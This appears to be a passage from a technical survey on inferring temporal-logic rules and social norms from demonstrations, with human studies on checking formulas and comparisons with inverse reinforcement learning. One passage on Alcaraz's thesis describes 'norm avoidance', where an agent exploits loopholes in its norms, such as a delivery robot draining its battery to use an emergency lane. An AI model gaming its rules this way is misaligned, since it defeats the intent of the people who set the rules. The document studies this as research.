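Other planners are given the rule but face uncertainty about something else. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows for transition probabilities that are not known exactly. In *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions* (Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara, 2023), the robot can't be sure which events have happened. If the instruction is "go to a and then b, or go to c and then d", and the detector reports a with probability 0.8 and c with 0.2, the robot holds a belief over two formulas for what remains to be done. It updates this belief as it acts and learns when to consult the detector, since an unnecessary reading can add confusion. The belief has the same form as the one in Shah and colleagues' planner, so a similar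 method might let a robot learn when to consult a person about the rule itself.

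## Whether people can check an inferred rule

Researchers often recommend inferred formulas because people can read them. In principle, someone who sees G¬t ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U p) can notice a mistake and correct it before the robot acts. If people could do this reliably, they would catch many of the errors described so far, such as a habit mistaken for a rule or a prohibition that the demonstrations never tested.

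Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence that people can interpret formal specifications. They searched a publication database and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could. Three cited social-science research in support of their method, but no paper tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors. Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment.

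### Would this specification always win?

Most of the 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers at MIT, and a few came from formal methods research groups. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods, meaning they rated themselves at least 4 out of 5 and their explanations supported the rating.

The task was a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue robots had to reach a flag and bring it home without coming too close to any red robots, which never moved. Each participant saw 30 of 60 pairs of a starting position and an STL specification. The specification limited how the blue robots could move, and they might follow any plan that satisfied it. Participants chose one of three answers and rated their confidence:

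- valid: every plan that satisfies the specification wins;
- invalid, because no plan satisfies it;
- invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, as English text with one statement per line, and as decision trees. They measured complexity by the number of symbols (17 to 49) and the depth of nesting (2 to 4 levels).

On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 questions correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would average 33%, and always answering "valid" would average 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

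Participants' mistakes were mostly accepting invalid specifications. They were right more often than wrong when the specification was valid (p = 0.001), but wrong more often than right when it allowed a losing plan (p < 0.0001). Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. In a real system, people with this habit would approve dangerous specifications.

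People who knew formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and their scores varied widely. They were also highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Education predicted accuracy, but the format and complexity of the specifications and the age of the participants had no significant effect. Participants preferred the English text but weren't more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main problem. More complex specifications did produce slightly more errors, and Siu and colleagues think stronger factors may have hidden a real effect of complexity.

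### How this compares with approving one's own rule

Like these participants, anyone who approves an inferred rule has to consider every behaviour the rule allows and look for an unwanted one. People are even more tempted to stop at the first good plan when the rule was inferred from their own demonstrations, because the learner chose the rule to fit those demonstrations.

In other ways the experiment was harder than approving a household rule. Participants had to learn a new game and a new notation, and each question could involve a different map. The table rule has about eleven symbols, fewer than any specification in the study, and it concerns a room the person knows. But the participants knew exactly what counted as winning, whereas people may have only vague wishes about their own kitchens. Siu and colleagues also point out that real mistakes have consequences, while a wrong answer in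 the study only meant a smaller payment.

The study's question also misses some errors. Suppose the learner mistakes the cupboard habit for a rule and returns G¬t ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U p). Every run that satisfies this rule produces a correctly set table, so the rule is valid by the study's definition. The person has to ask whether the rule forbids anything they would accept to find the spurious ordering.

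### Making people show their work

Siu and new colleagues then tried a teaching method in which students work through examples themselves. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), 55 adults played a simpler game in which one blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each person judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols as valid or invalid, so guessing would average 50% correct.

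The control group answered directly. The other two groups first had to draw runs that satisfied the specification, either three winning runs before answering "valid" or one losing run before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a program checked whether each run satisfied the specification.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
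| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance but did not differ significantly from one another. After Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, each group had about 15 members, and individual scores varied by about 15 points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of ten points. Hurley and colleagues consider an accuracy of 60 to 70% unacceptable for most practical uses. Unlike in the 2023 study, validity did not significantly affect accuracy, so the bias towards "valid" did not clearly reappear.

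Without feedback, 34% of the runs people drew broke the specification. But when a specification allowed a loss, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. Three winning runs can't prove that no losing run exists, and drawing them may have reassured people. One participant avoided this by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for losing runs that a specification allows, or having a program generate them. For STL, the program could show runs that satisfy the formula by only a small margin.

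### One task written in two ways

The way a formula is written may matter more than the 2023 results suggest. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) proposes a version of LTLf with several levels, in which a short formula at the top gives the order of the subtasks and each subtask has its own formula below. An ordinary "flat" formula puts all the requirements in one line.

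One study surveyed 25 people with a science or engineering background and kept the answers of 20, dropping those who did badly on the factual questions. For each of seven block-sorting tasks, participants chose whether the hierarchical or the flat formula was clearer, and 73% of the choices were for the hierarchical one. Participants then matched formulas to one of four English descriptions. They were right 86% of the time with hierarchical formulas and 65% with flat ones, and took an average of 47 seconds with hierarchical formulas and 78 seconds with flat ones.

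This is a large difference, but choosing between four descriptions is easier than considering every run a formula allows. The paired formulas were also not equivalent. In one task, the robot had to place a circle before a diamond. The flat formula forbids picking up the diamond until the circle is in place, but the hierarchical one allows a robot that can carry both to pick up the diamond early, as long as it places the circle first. A reader could match either formula to the right description without noticing this difference.

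### Judging behaviour instead of formulas

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool that lets people compare several candidate rules by judging examples. The candidates may come from a language model. PICK finds examples that some candidates accept and others reject, and the user accepts or rejects each one. It drops a candidate after two of the user's answers contradict it, and stops when one well-supported candidate or none remains.

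They compared this method with reading the candidates directly, using two kinds of formal language: regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, and access-control policies, which state who may view or change a document. One group of 50 people chose from a list of candidates or answered that none was right. Two other groups of 50 judged examples, one with the list in view and the other without it. The table shows the percentage of correct results.

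| Problem | Read the list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Times of day | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Calendar dates | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Accounting documents | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Student grades | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Network equipment | 46 | 60 | 64 |

People who judged examples scored higher than those who read the candidates on every problem, though the difference was not significant for variable names and network equipment. For calendar dates, where no candidate was correct, most people who judged examples eliminated them all, while most readers picked one. None of the thirteen readers who regularly used regular expressions solved both the strings and the dates problems. Showing the list of candidates to people who judged examples made no significant difference.

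The evidence for LTL is less direct because no group read formulas. Fifty people, who weren't required to know LTL, judged traces of coloured lights and reached the correct formula in 56% of cases. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL wrote formulas for the same three descriptions, and 43% and 44% of these were correct. Writing a formula is a different task from checking one, so this comparison doesn't show that judging traces works better than reading formulas.

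Most of the advantage came from the description "red is on in exactly one state". One of the candidates was F(r ∧ X G¬r), which means that red is on at some point and never afterwards. It also accepts a light that is red for two steps and then stays off. This is easier to see from the trace, where a person only has to count the red steps, than from the formula.

Even so, 44% of the LTL results were wrong. In early trials with regular expressions, PICK dropped a candidate after one contrary answer, and many participants ended up with no candidates. Roy and Huang's learner also drops formulas after a single label, so it would probably eliminate the correct one fairly often with teachers like these participants. The participants also judged descriptions that the researchers had written, not rules inferred from their own demonstrations.

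### What each check catches

A program can check a formula without asking anyone. It translates the formula into an automaton and searches for traces that the automaton accepts. It can then answer several questions:

- Does any trace satisfy the formula?
- Does every trace satisfy it, which would make it trivial?
- Can a single trace satisfy both the formula and a known rule?
- Does the formula imply a known safety rule?
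- Does removing a clause change which traces the formula accepts?

The table compares these checks with the other methods on four errors in the table-setting rule. The learned rule accepts "allowed" runs and rejects "forbidden" ones.

| Error | Reading the formula | Judging allowed runs | Judging forbidden runs | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| needless "plate before bowl" | helps if the reader understands U and questions the clause | never reveals it | a bowl-first run reveals it | find nothing, unless a known rule requires the bowl first |
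| missing "no contact" | helps if the reader notices the gap | a run with contact reveals it | never reveals it | find it if "no contact" is on the list of known rules |
| ¬G t in place of G¬t | helps if the reader knows the difference | a run with brief contact reveals it | never reveals it | find that the clause is trivial, if the arm always starts clear |
| both "plate before bowl" and "bowl before plate" | the clash is fairly easy to see | none to judge, if the robot places one piece at a time | any normal run reveals it | find the conflict, given the same assumption |

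The last two errors show why automatic checks may need a model of the environment. Under the definition of U given at the start, both orderings hold if the plate and bowl land in the same step, so a check over all possible traces would find no conflict.

People can discover that a rule is too loose only by checking runs it allows, and that it is too strict only by checking runs it forbids. Choosing forbidden runs at random works badly. The rule with the needless ordering rejects 3,941 of the 4,096 four-step traces over p, b and t, but a person who doesn't care about the order would accept only 70 of those (under 2%). The rule correctly rejects the rest, because the arm touches the centrepiece or a piece never arrives.

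A better method is to look for a run that breaks only one clause and ask the person whether it is acceptable. For G¬t ∧ F p ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U p), the run ∅, {b}, {p, b} breaks only the ordering clause, ¬b U p. The person accepts this run, so the clause is too strict. The shorter formula G¬t ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U p) is equivalent, but its last clause is also the only one that requires a plate. To test that clause, the program might show ∅, {b}, and when the person rejects it because there is no plate, the ordering seems justified. The redundant clause F p is therefore useful for this kind of check.

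Some tools combine these approaches. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which shows example behaviours of a formula so that its writer can compare them with what they intended. The researchers found it useful even with their background in logic, but they were reporting their own experience, not the results of a user study. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes that each formula a language model writes come with the model's explanation and a timeline picture. Prasad and colleagues warn that a language model may share people's misconceptions about a notation, so its explanation could repeat the mistake in the formula.

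### The case for readable formulas

People with training do better than these experiments might suggest. In a study described by Siu and colleagues, students in a class on Z, another specification language, interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. In studies by Greenman and colleagues, people who knew LTL translated formulas into English well but made many mistakes translating English into LTL. These results suggest that trained people can explain what a formula means, but they are weaker evidence that the same people can foresee everything it allows.

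By reading inferred rules, people have also found errors such as the spurious clauses in the air-combat formulas. They can spot an unwanted clause without imagining every possible run. Someone who reads "the bowl must wait for the plate" in plain English might object at once, but neither STL study tested this.

Siu and colleagues don't rule out that formulas can help people understand a system. They suggest asking people to choose between several specifications, showing them example behaviours, and rewriting formulas in more usable forms. Readers in Prasad and colleagues' study did poorly when choosing from a list and better when judging examples.

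People can also check a formula without reading it, by judging runs that a program chooses for them. PICK can find informative examples only because its languages let a program negate rules, combine them and test whether two are equivalent. LTL allows these operations, but there is generally no practical way to do them exactly with neural networks.

This still leaves errors in the propositions themselves. Someone who judges only traces would not notice an upside-down plate, but someone who watched the robot would.

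## Inferring social and moral norms from behaviour

In the methods described so far, a person demonstrates a task to the learner or gives it feedback. Social and moral norms are rules that members of a group expect one another to follow, and usually nobody demonstrates them to a learner. A robot that joins a household sees people in their daily lives and has to work out which regularities in their behaviour are rules that also apply to it.

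### Prohibitions and obligations as formulas

A prohibition has the form G¬x, or G(q → ¬x) if it applies only under a condition q. An obligation usually has a trigger and a deadline. For example, G(q → F[0,k] x) means that whenever q holds, x must follow within k steps. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) uses rules of both kinds. One obligation requires a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty.

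An observer can gather evidence about an unconditional prohibition at every step, from everyone it applies to. For an obligation, the observer gets evidence only after the trigger, and perhaps only from the one person responsible. If the recording stops five steps after the river gets dirty, before the cleaner has acted or the deadline has passed, the observer can't tell whether the cleaner would have met the deadline. The obligation's LTLf formula is false on this short trace, but a learner should treat the case as undecided. People also break norms, so a single violation shouldn't rule out a candidate norm, as it would in version-space learning.

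### Fewer violations than a random agent

Kasenberg and Scheutz instead measure how far behaviour departs from a formula, and compare the result with that of a random agent. Their 2017 method works as follows:

1. The program translates the candidate formula into a Rabin automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts or rejects an infinite trace according to which of its states recur forever.
2. It combines the automaton with the MDP. A state of this product consists of a state of the world and a state of the automaton, so it records how far the formula has progressed.
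3. At each step t, the automaton can read the step as usual or skip it at a cost of γ^t, where γ is a discount factor. The violation cost of a run is the lowest total cost at which the remaining steps satisfy the formula.
4. For the random agent, the program computes the expected violation cost recursively. The cost of a product state is an average over random actions and their outcomes, with the cheaper of reading and skipping chosen each time. States from which the formula can no longer come true get the maximum cost, 1/(1 − γ).
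5. For an observed run, it finds the cheapest pattern of skips and assumes that the agent acts randomly after the recording ends.
6. The score is the observed cost minus the random cost, so lower is better.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an arm moving at random touches the centrepiece at one step in five. The random cost of G¬t is then 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. If a four-step run has no contact, its cost is what the random agent would incur afterwards, 0.9⁴ × 2 = 1.31, so its score is 1.31 − 2 = −0.69. Contact at step 2 adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the cost and raises the score to +0.12, which is worse than random.

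This score depends on what happened, which may differ from what the agent was trying to do. A second version replaces the observed cost with the expected violation cost of a policy based on the agent's actions. In each product state the agent visited, this policy picks at random among the actions the agent took there, and in all other states it picks at random among all actions.

The choice between scoring outcomes and scoring actions matters in SlimChance, a world with a good state and a bad one. The action "try" leads to the good state 1% of the time, and "don't try" never does. A demonstrator whose rule was "always be in the good state" tried at every step and succeeded once across three runs of ten steps. Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for formulas by genetic programming, which recombines and mutates a population of 100 formulas over 50 generations, and kept those that no other formula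 beat on both fit and length. In 20 searches with the outcome-based score, 18 returned only "always false" and two found the correct rule. All 20 searches with the action-based score found it. The "always false" results are odd, because any behaviour violates that formula at every step, so the comparison with random behaviour should give it no advantage.

In the other test, a robot vacuumed a dirty room and recharged when its battery ran low. Its rule was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. No search returned this rule, because "the room is clean again and again" is shorter and fitted slightly better. All 20 searches also returned "the room is always clean", although the room was never clean during the demonstrations. A version-space learner would have discarded this formula. It scored well here, presumably because the robot ended the recording with a charged battery and little dirt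 left, while a robot that acts randomly from the start tends to run its battery flat.

The vacuum world has only 77 states, but a search with the action-based score took 9 hours and 9 minutes on average. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider the method intractable for much larger problems. The method also assumes a known MDP with no other agents, and the search covered only formulas that begin with G.

### Which norm gives way

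A person may break one norm to keep another. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) extends the skipping idea to a robot that plans with several norms. Each norm is a formula with a weight w. At every step t, the robot keeps or suspends each norm separately, and suspending one adds a penalty of w · γ^t. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty.

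Their simulated vacuum robot has four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to yourself (200), and don't let people get injured (40,000). The table shows three conflicts, with γ = 0.99.

| Situation | Costs of the options | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| a puddle that would damage the robot and dries in three steps | wait: 2.97; vacuum: 200 | waits |
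| broken glass, and no way to warn the person | leave it for one step: at least 5,001; vacuum: 200 | vacuums and damages itself |
| broken glass, and a person on the phone whom the robot can warn | warn and leave the glass: 103.96; vacuum: 200 | interrupts the call and leaves the glass |

In the second situation, the person walks into the room with probability 0.125 at each step, which gives 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. In the third, the person is still on the phone with probability 0.8 when the robot arrives, so the penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The penalty for leaving the room dirty forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

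The third decision depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.995, the penalty for the dirty room would be 200 and the total would be about 204, so the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. But γ has nothing to do with how much either norm matters. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable, but they do it to keep the totals finite.

Planning time and memory grow exponentially with the number of norms. Designers also have to supply the weights, because the 2017 method infers formulas without them. People's choices between violations could provide the weights, as in the study where Wilde and colleagues had participants revise their own traffic rules.

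### Learning norms from neighbours

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan place the learner in a group. Their agents gain reward by eating apples, which regrow more slowly when the orchard is bare or the river is dirty. Markings show who owns each territory, and each agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, farmer or egalitarian.

Each agent assigns a probability to each of 68 possible norms. A penalty for breaking norms it believes in reduces its reward. When an obligation falls due, the agent stops collecting apples and plans how to meet the obligation.

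An agent learns a norm by comparing how probable others' actions would be with and without it. It assumes that others choose an action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's long-run value to them. Suppose a neighbour can take apples from someone else's land (Q = 2) or walk past (Q = 1), and a norm against taking them would lower the value of taking to −2. Walking past has probability 0.27 without the norm and 0.95 with it, so the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 3.5 each time the neighbour walks past and fall by a factor of about 15 each time the neighbour takes apples.

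The learner also assumes that everyone follows the same norms and already knows them. This lets it pool observations from all its neighbours without inferring what each of them believes. The assumption fails when the neighbours are also learning the norms, because the learner then treats their guesses as knowledge.

In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. The experienced agents practised up to five norms, such as paying the cleaner in apples and staying off other people's apple trees. The table shows recall (the share of practised norms that the learner accepted) and precision (the share of accepted norms that were practised), averaged over 13 runs.

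| Norms practised | Recall, 75 steps | Recall, 300 steps | Precision, 75 steps | Precision, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Learning was fast compared with the millions of steps that methods without a model of the world need. But with five norms in force, the learner accepted roughly 13, of which about four were real, and longer observation lowered precision. Some of the extra norms were weaker versions of real ones, such as cleaning at 40% dirt instead of 30%. The program updates each norm separately, so behaviour that one norm already explains also counts as evidence for similar norms. Other extra norms arose by accident, such as a ban on anyone moving when the river is more than 55% dirty, which the learner inferred because the cleaner never let it get that dirty.

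The learner made the opposite mistake with the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, assigning it an average probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed. The learner treated these failures as evidence that there was no such duty.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then replaced ageing agents with newcomers who knew no norms. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. This was partly because a newcomer had at most two agents in each role to learn from. Every ten steps, agents also resampled which norms to follow, so they sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through.

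In a last experiment, three agents started without any norms and tried out candidate norms. They converged on a shared set, though many of the norms in it served no purpose. When an agent tests a norm, it gives its neighbours evidence for that norm, and their compliance then confirms the agent's guess.

### Habits, temptations and bad norms

Both learning methods compare behaviour with a baseline. Nearly all purposeful behaviour looks unusual against a random baseline, so "never walk into a wall" would score well although it is not a social norm. A self-interested baseline gives that rule almost no support, since people avoid walls anyway, but it also gives almost no support to any norm that nobody is tempted to break. In the apple example, if taking the fruit were worth −2 to the neighbour even without a norm, walking past would raise the odds of the norm by only 5%.

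This is a serious gap for a robot, which may have reasons to break a norm that people do not have. Nobody in a family wants to store cutlery in the baby's cot, so the fact that they never do it is little evidence that it is forbidden, but a robot might use the cot because it is the nearest flat surface. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a learner could present demonstrators with new or altered situations, which might include ones where following the norm is inconvenient. Some situations are too dangerous to stage, so people would need to tell the robot the rule in those cases.

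A self-interested baseline also requires knowing what people want. Someone who leaves the neighbour's apples alone because of an allergy looks just like someone who respects property. Watching several people helps, because they are unlikely to share the allergy. It helps less with a habit that the whole group shares, which can look like a rule, as the cupboard habit did. People's reactions to a violation would be better evidence. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that punishment is both a sign that a norm exists and a motive to follow it, but their experiments did not include punishment.

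Even a correctly inferred norm may be a bad one. If most drivers exceed the speed limit, a learner that tolerates some violations will infer a higher limit. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that some norms are harmful, and that giving agents a built-in motive to comply helps such norms persist. They suggest that agents should also reason about what a norm is for and adapt it to new circumstances. An inferred formula describes what people do, so deciding whether a robot should do the same takes further judgement.

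### Excuses and permissions

Some violations are excusable. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, invents a privacy law with three provisions. The first forbids collecting personal data without a court order. The second excuses illegal collection if the collector destroys the data before reading it. The third forbids collecting medical data unless the collector is permitted to collect personal data.

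Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds of data, then destroys the personal data unread. This excuses its collection of the personal data but not of the other kind. Governatori translates the law into LTL, writing "permitted" as F ("eventually"), and finds that the company's conduct satisfies the translation. He concludes that LTL may be unsuitable for norms.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault. To permit something is not to predict that it will happen. They describe the runs directly, with A for collecting personal data, B for destroying it, C for a court order and D for collecting medical data:

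| Kind of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| compliant after an excuse | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) |
| violating | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))) |

Every run falls into exactly one class, and the company's run is a violation. (B omits the condition that nobody reads the data first, which Alechina and colleagues say "until" could express.) For a learner, an excused violation is evidence for the norm, since people rarely make amends for something that was allowed. The violation cost doesn't reflect this, because it counts the skipped step whether or not the person makes amends.

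Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no LTL operator can mean "it is obligatory that", although LTL can describe the runs that comply with an obligation. For example, the runs that comply with "p is obligatory when q" are those that satisfy G(q → p). To prove that no such operator exists, suppose one did and was true of exactly the runs that comply with the obligation. The operator's negation would mean "it is not obligatory", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so every run complies with it and makes the negation true. A run that complies with the obligation would then make both the operator and its negation true, which is impossible.

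Exceptions then have to go into the condition. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. As a formula, this is G((red ∧ ¬(right ∧ safe)) → ¬proceed). A learner that only sees drivers wait at red lights will infer the rule without its exception, because no demonstration shows a driver using it.

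Even when a person writes the norms, translating them is laborious. The algorithm of Neufeld and colleagues checks every combination of propositions for a violation, about a million combinations for 20 propositions. Its basic version uses only states, not actions. Given "stop at a red light", it forbids being at a red light at all, because the state doesn't include whether the car is stopping. A second version includes actions, but still has trouble with duties that arise only after a violation, such as the duty to destroy the data.

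### Learning the exceptions

More recent work mostly trains agents to follow norms that a person has supplied. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) penalises an agent for violations, and its case studies cover exceptions, deadlines and duties that arise after a violation.

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), describes a pipeline called π-NoCCHIO, in which simulated advisers represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. The advisers argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the verdict becomes a training signal for the agent, which is an autonomous taxi in the experiments.

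The ARIA algorithm extracts these arguments from behavioural data by looking for circumstances that suspend a norm and further circumstances that restore it. Somebody has to identify the norm beforehand, so ARIA solves only part of the problem that Kasenberg and Scheutz posed.

Alcaraz also identifies a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits loopholes in its norms much as other agents exploit flaws in a reward. For example, a delivery robot that may use the emergency lane only when its battery is nearly empty could let the battery run down to take that faster lane. The thesis proposes ways to limit such behaviour and tests them in small MDPs. Norm avoidance makes errors in learned exceptions more serious, because the agent can exploit an exception that the learner inferred by mistake.

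## Inferred formulas compared with inferred rewards

Most methods that learn a task from demonstrations infer a numerical reward or copy the demonstrator's policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward. It assumes that the demonstrator acts in an MDP and tries to maximise the sum of the rewards at each step, usually discounted. Given the rest of the MDP, it returns a reward function, often a weighted sum of features such as speed or distance from an obstacle. A planner can then compute a policy that maximises this reward.

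In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identify the main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and every demonstration is optimal, just as every demonstration satisfies the formula "true". Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that the zero reward also can't be used to predict behaviour, because an agent that has it could act at random or repeat one action forever. Ng and Russell prefer the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. Later methods often use maximum entropy, which the formula learners described earlier borrowed from IRL.

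### Tasks that depend on history

A reward in an MDP normally depends only on the current state and action, so a reward for the final arrangement of the table cannot penalise placing the bowl before the plate. A designer could add the order of placement to the state, but only if they already suspected that it mattered.

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tested this limit on a simulated care robot. The robot should give care for as long as the patient wants it. At each step, the patient signals consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with probability 0.1. The state records which signal, if any, is occurring and whether the robot gave care at the previous step. A planner that knew the rule produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and IRL inferred a reward with one weight for each of the six states. In each of 500 trials, the resulting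 policy chose the wrong action in 30% to 70% of steps.

The state contains enough information for the robot to act correctly, although Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the poor results to missing history. Using only the state, the robot can obey each signal and otherwise repeat its last action. A reward for each pair of state and action could teach this by giving 1 for obeying a signal or for repeating the last action when there is no signal, and 0 otherwise. The experiment instead used rewards that depended only on the state. In this world, the current state doesn't affect what an action leads to, so with such rewards the best action is the same in every state. A robot that always gives care, or never does, is wrong about half the time, which matches the results.

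The general argument doesn't depend on this example. If something else interrupted the care, such as a flat battery, a robot that repeats its last action would forget the patient's consent. Kasenberg and colleagues object to adding the last signal to the state. They argue that designers can't know what to record without nearly knowing the norm, and that recording everything is intractable. The learner could instead work out what to record while it learns the task, either by translating a candidate formula into an automaton or by using the reward machines mentioned earlier.

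Kasenberg and colleagues did not run their own formula learner on the care task. They say it could find the rule in principle but would take a long time. They did run it on demonstrators that followed no rule and moved around a 4×4 grid to maximise randomly generated rewards. In many of the 50 trials, a robot that followed an inferred formula earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. This may be because the best policy in such a grid is often to reach a good cell and stay near it, which a short formula can describe.

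They relate this result to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it does. In their view, it can be useful to assume a demonstrator follows a rule even when it doesn't. The grid experiment supports this for simple rewards, but it doesn't test rewards that balance several aims.

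### Combining tasks learned separately

If one person teaches a robot to recharge and another teaches it to avoid lava, a formula learner can join the two results with "and". A robot rewarded only when both formulas are true must do both tasks to earn the reward.

Two learned rewards are harder to combine, because their sizes may not be comparable. In maximum-entropy IRL, the size of a reward reflects how consistently the demonstrator acted. Suppose one person teaches a robot to avoid lava and picks the better of two actions 73% of the time, while another teaches it to recharge and picks the better action 95% of the time. The learned values of the two actions then differ by about 1 for lava and about 3 for recharging. Adding the rewards makes recharging count for more than avoiding lava, although neither person specified that priority. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also discuss methods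 that combine rewards so that the resulting policy is nearly optimal for each, and warn that such a policy may still enter the lava.

Joining two formulas with "and" does not specify what the robot should do when the tasks conflict. The robot then needs weights or a ranking, and whoever supplies them faces the same problem of scale that arises when combining inferred rewards.

### One charging tile fewer

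Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues illustrate the problem of transfer with the recharging grid, without its water and drying tiles. They ran maximum-entropy IRL on the human demonstrations, with three features: whether the robot is on lava, on a charging tile, or wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot that maximised the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed the top-left charging tile and kept the reward and discount factor the same, the route that maximised the learned reward went through lava, although a safe route existed.

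Suppose, for example, that each step on a charging tile earns 1, each step on lava earns −1, and every other step earns 0. The robot stays on a charging tile once it gets there. If it arrives at step k, it earns 0.69^k / (1 − 0.69) in total.

| Route | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| near tile, 3 steps, no lava | 1.06 | no longer available |
| far tile, 4 steps, lava at step 2 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
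| far tile, 8 steps, around the lava | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Before the change, the near tile is the best choice whatever the lava penalty is, so the robot's good behaviour doesn't show whether the penalty is high enough. After the change, any penalty below about 1.19 sends the robot through the lava. With the same reward and a discount factor of 0.6, the detour would be the best route. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that a different discount factor can fix their example, but object that someone would have to notice the problem first.

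A route through lava violates the formula for this task, G¬lava ∧ F charge, for any layout and any discount factor, so a planner that satisfies the formula takes the detour.

The researchers chose the grid, the features and the tile to remove, so their example shows that a learned reward can fail in this way, but not how often it does. The comparison is also uneven, because IRL had to learn about the lava from demonstrations, whereas the robot in their experiment already had the lava formula and learned only the rule about drying. A formula learner might also have missed the lava rule if the person giving the demonstrations never had a reason to go near the lava.

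### Rewards learned in several worlds

Transfer also depends on where the demonstrations come from. Suppose a learned reward function gives +5 for picking up a plate and −5 for putting it down. If plates never slip and rewards aren't discounted, the two cancel out in any run that starts and ends with an empty hand, so demonstrations in that setting can't reveal the error. If the gripper sometimes slips, the robot can collect +5 repeatedly by picking up a plate, letting it fall without the penalty, and starting again.

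Researchers had already shown that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different worlds can remove such ambiguities. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the worlds. It first visits each available world, then collects demonstrations wherever they are likely to reveal the most about the reward.

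The experiments tested the method on random worlds with 20 states and five actions, using simulated experts. After 100 demonstrations, each method's policy was scored by how much less reward it earned than the best possible policy in the worst of 1,000 new worlds. The table shows this loss multiplied by 100. The ten training worlds in the first set all differed from one another to a similar degree, while some in the second set were much more alike than others.

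| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| infer a reward from one world | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| copy the expert's actions from one world | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| infer a reward from all ten worlds in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| infer a reward from worlds the learner chose | 2.9 | 12.6 |

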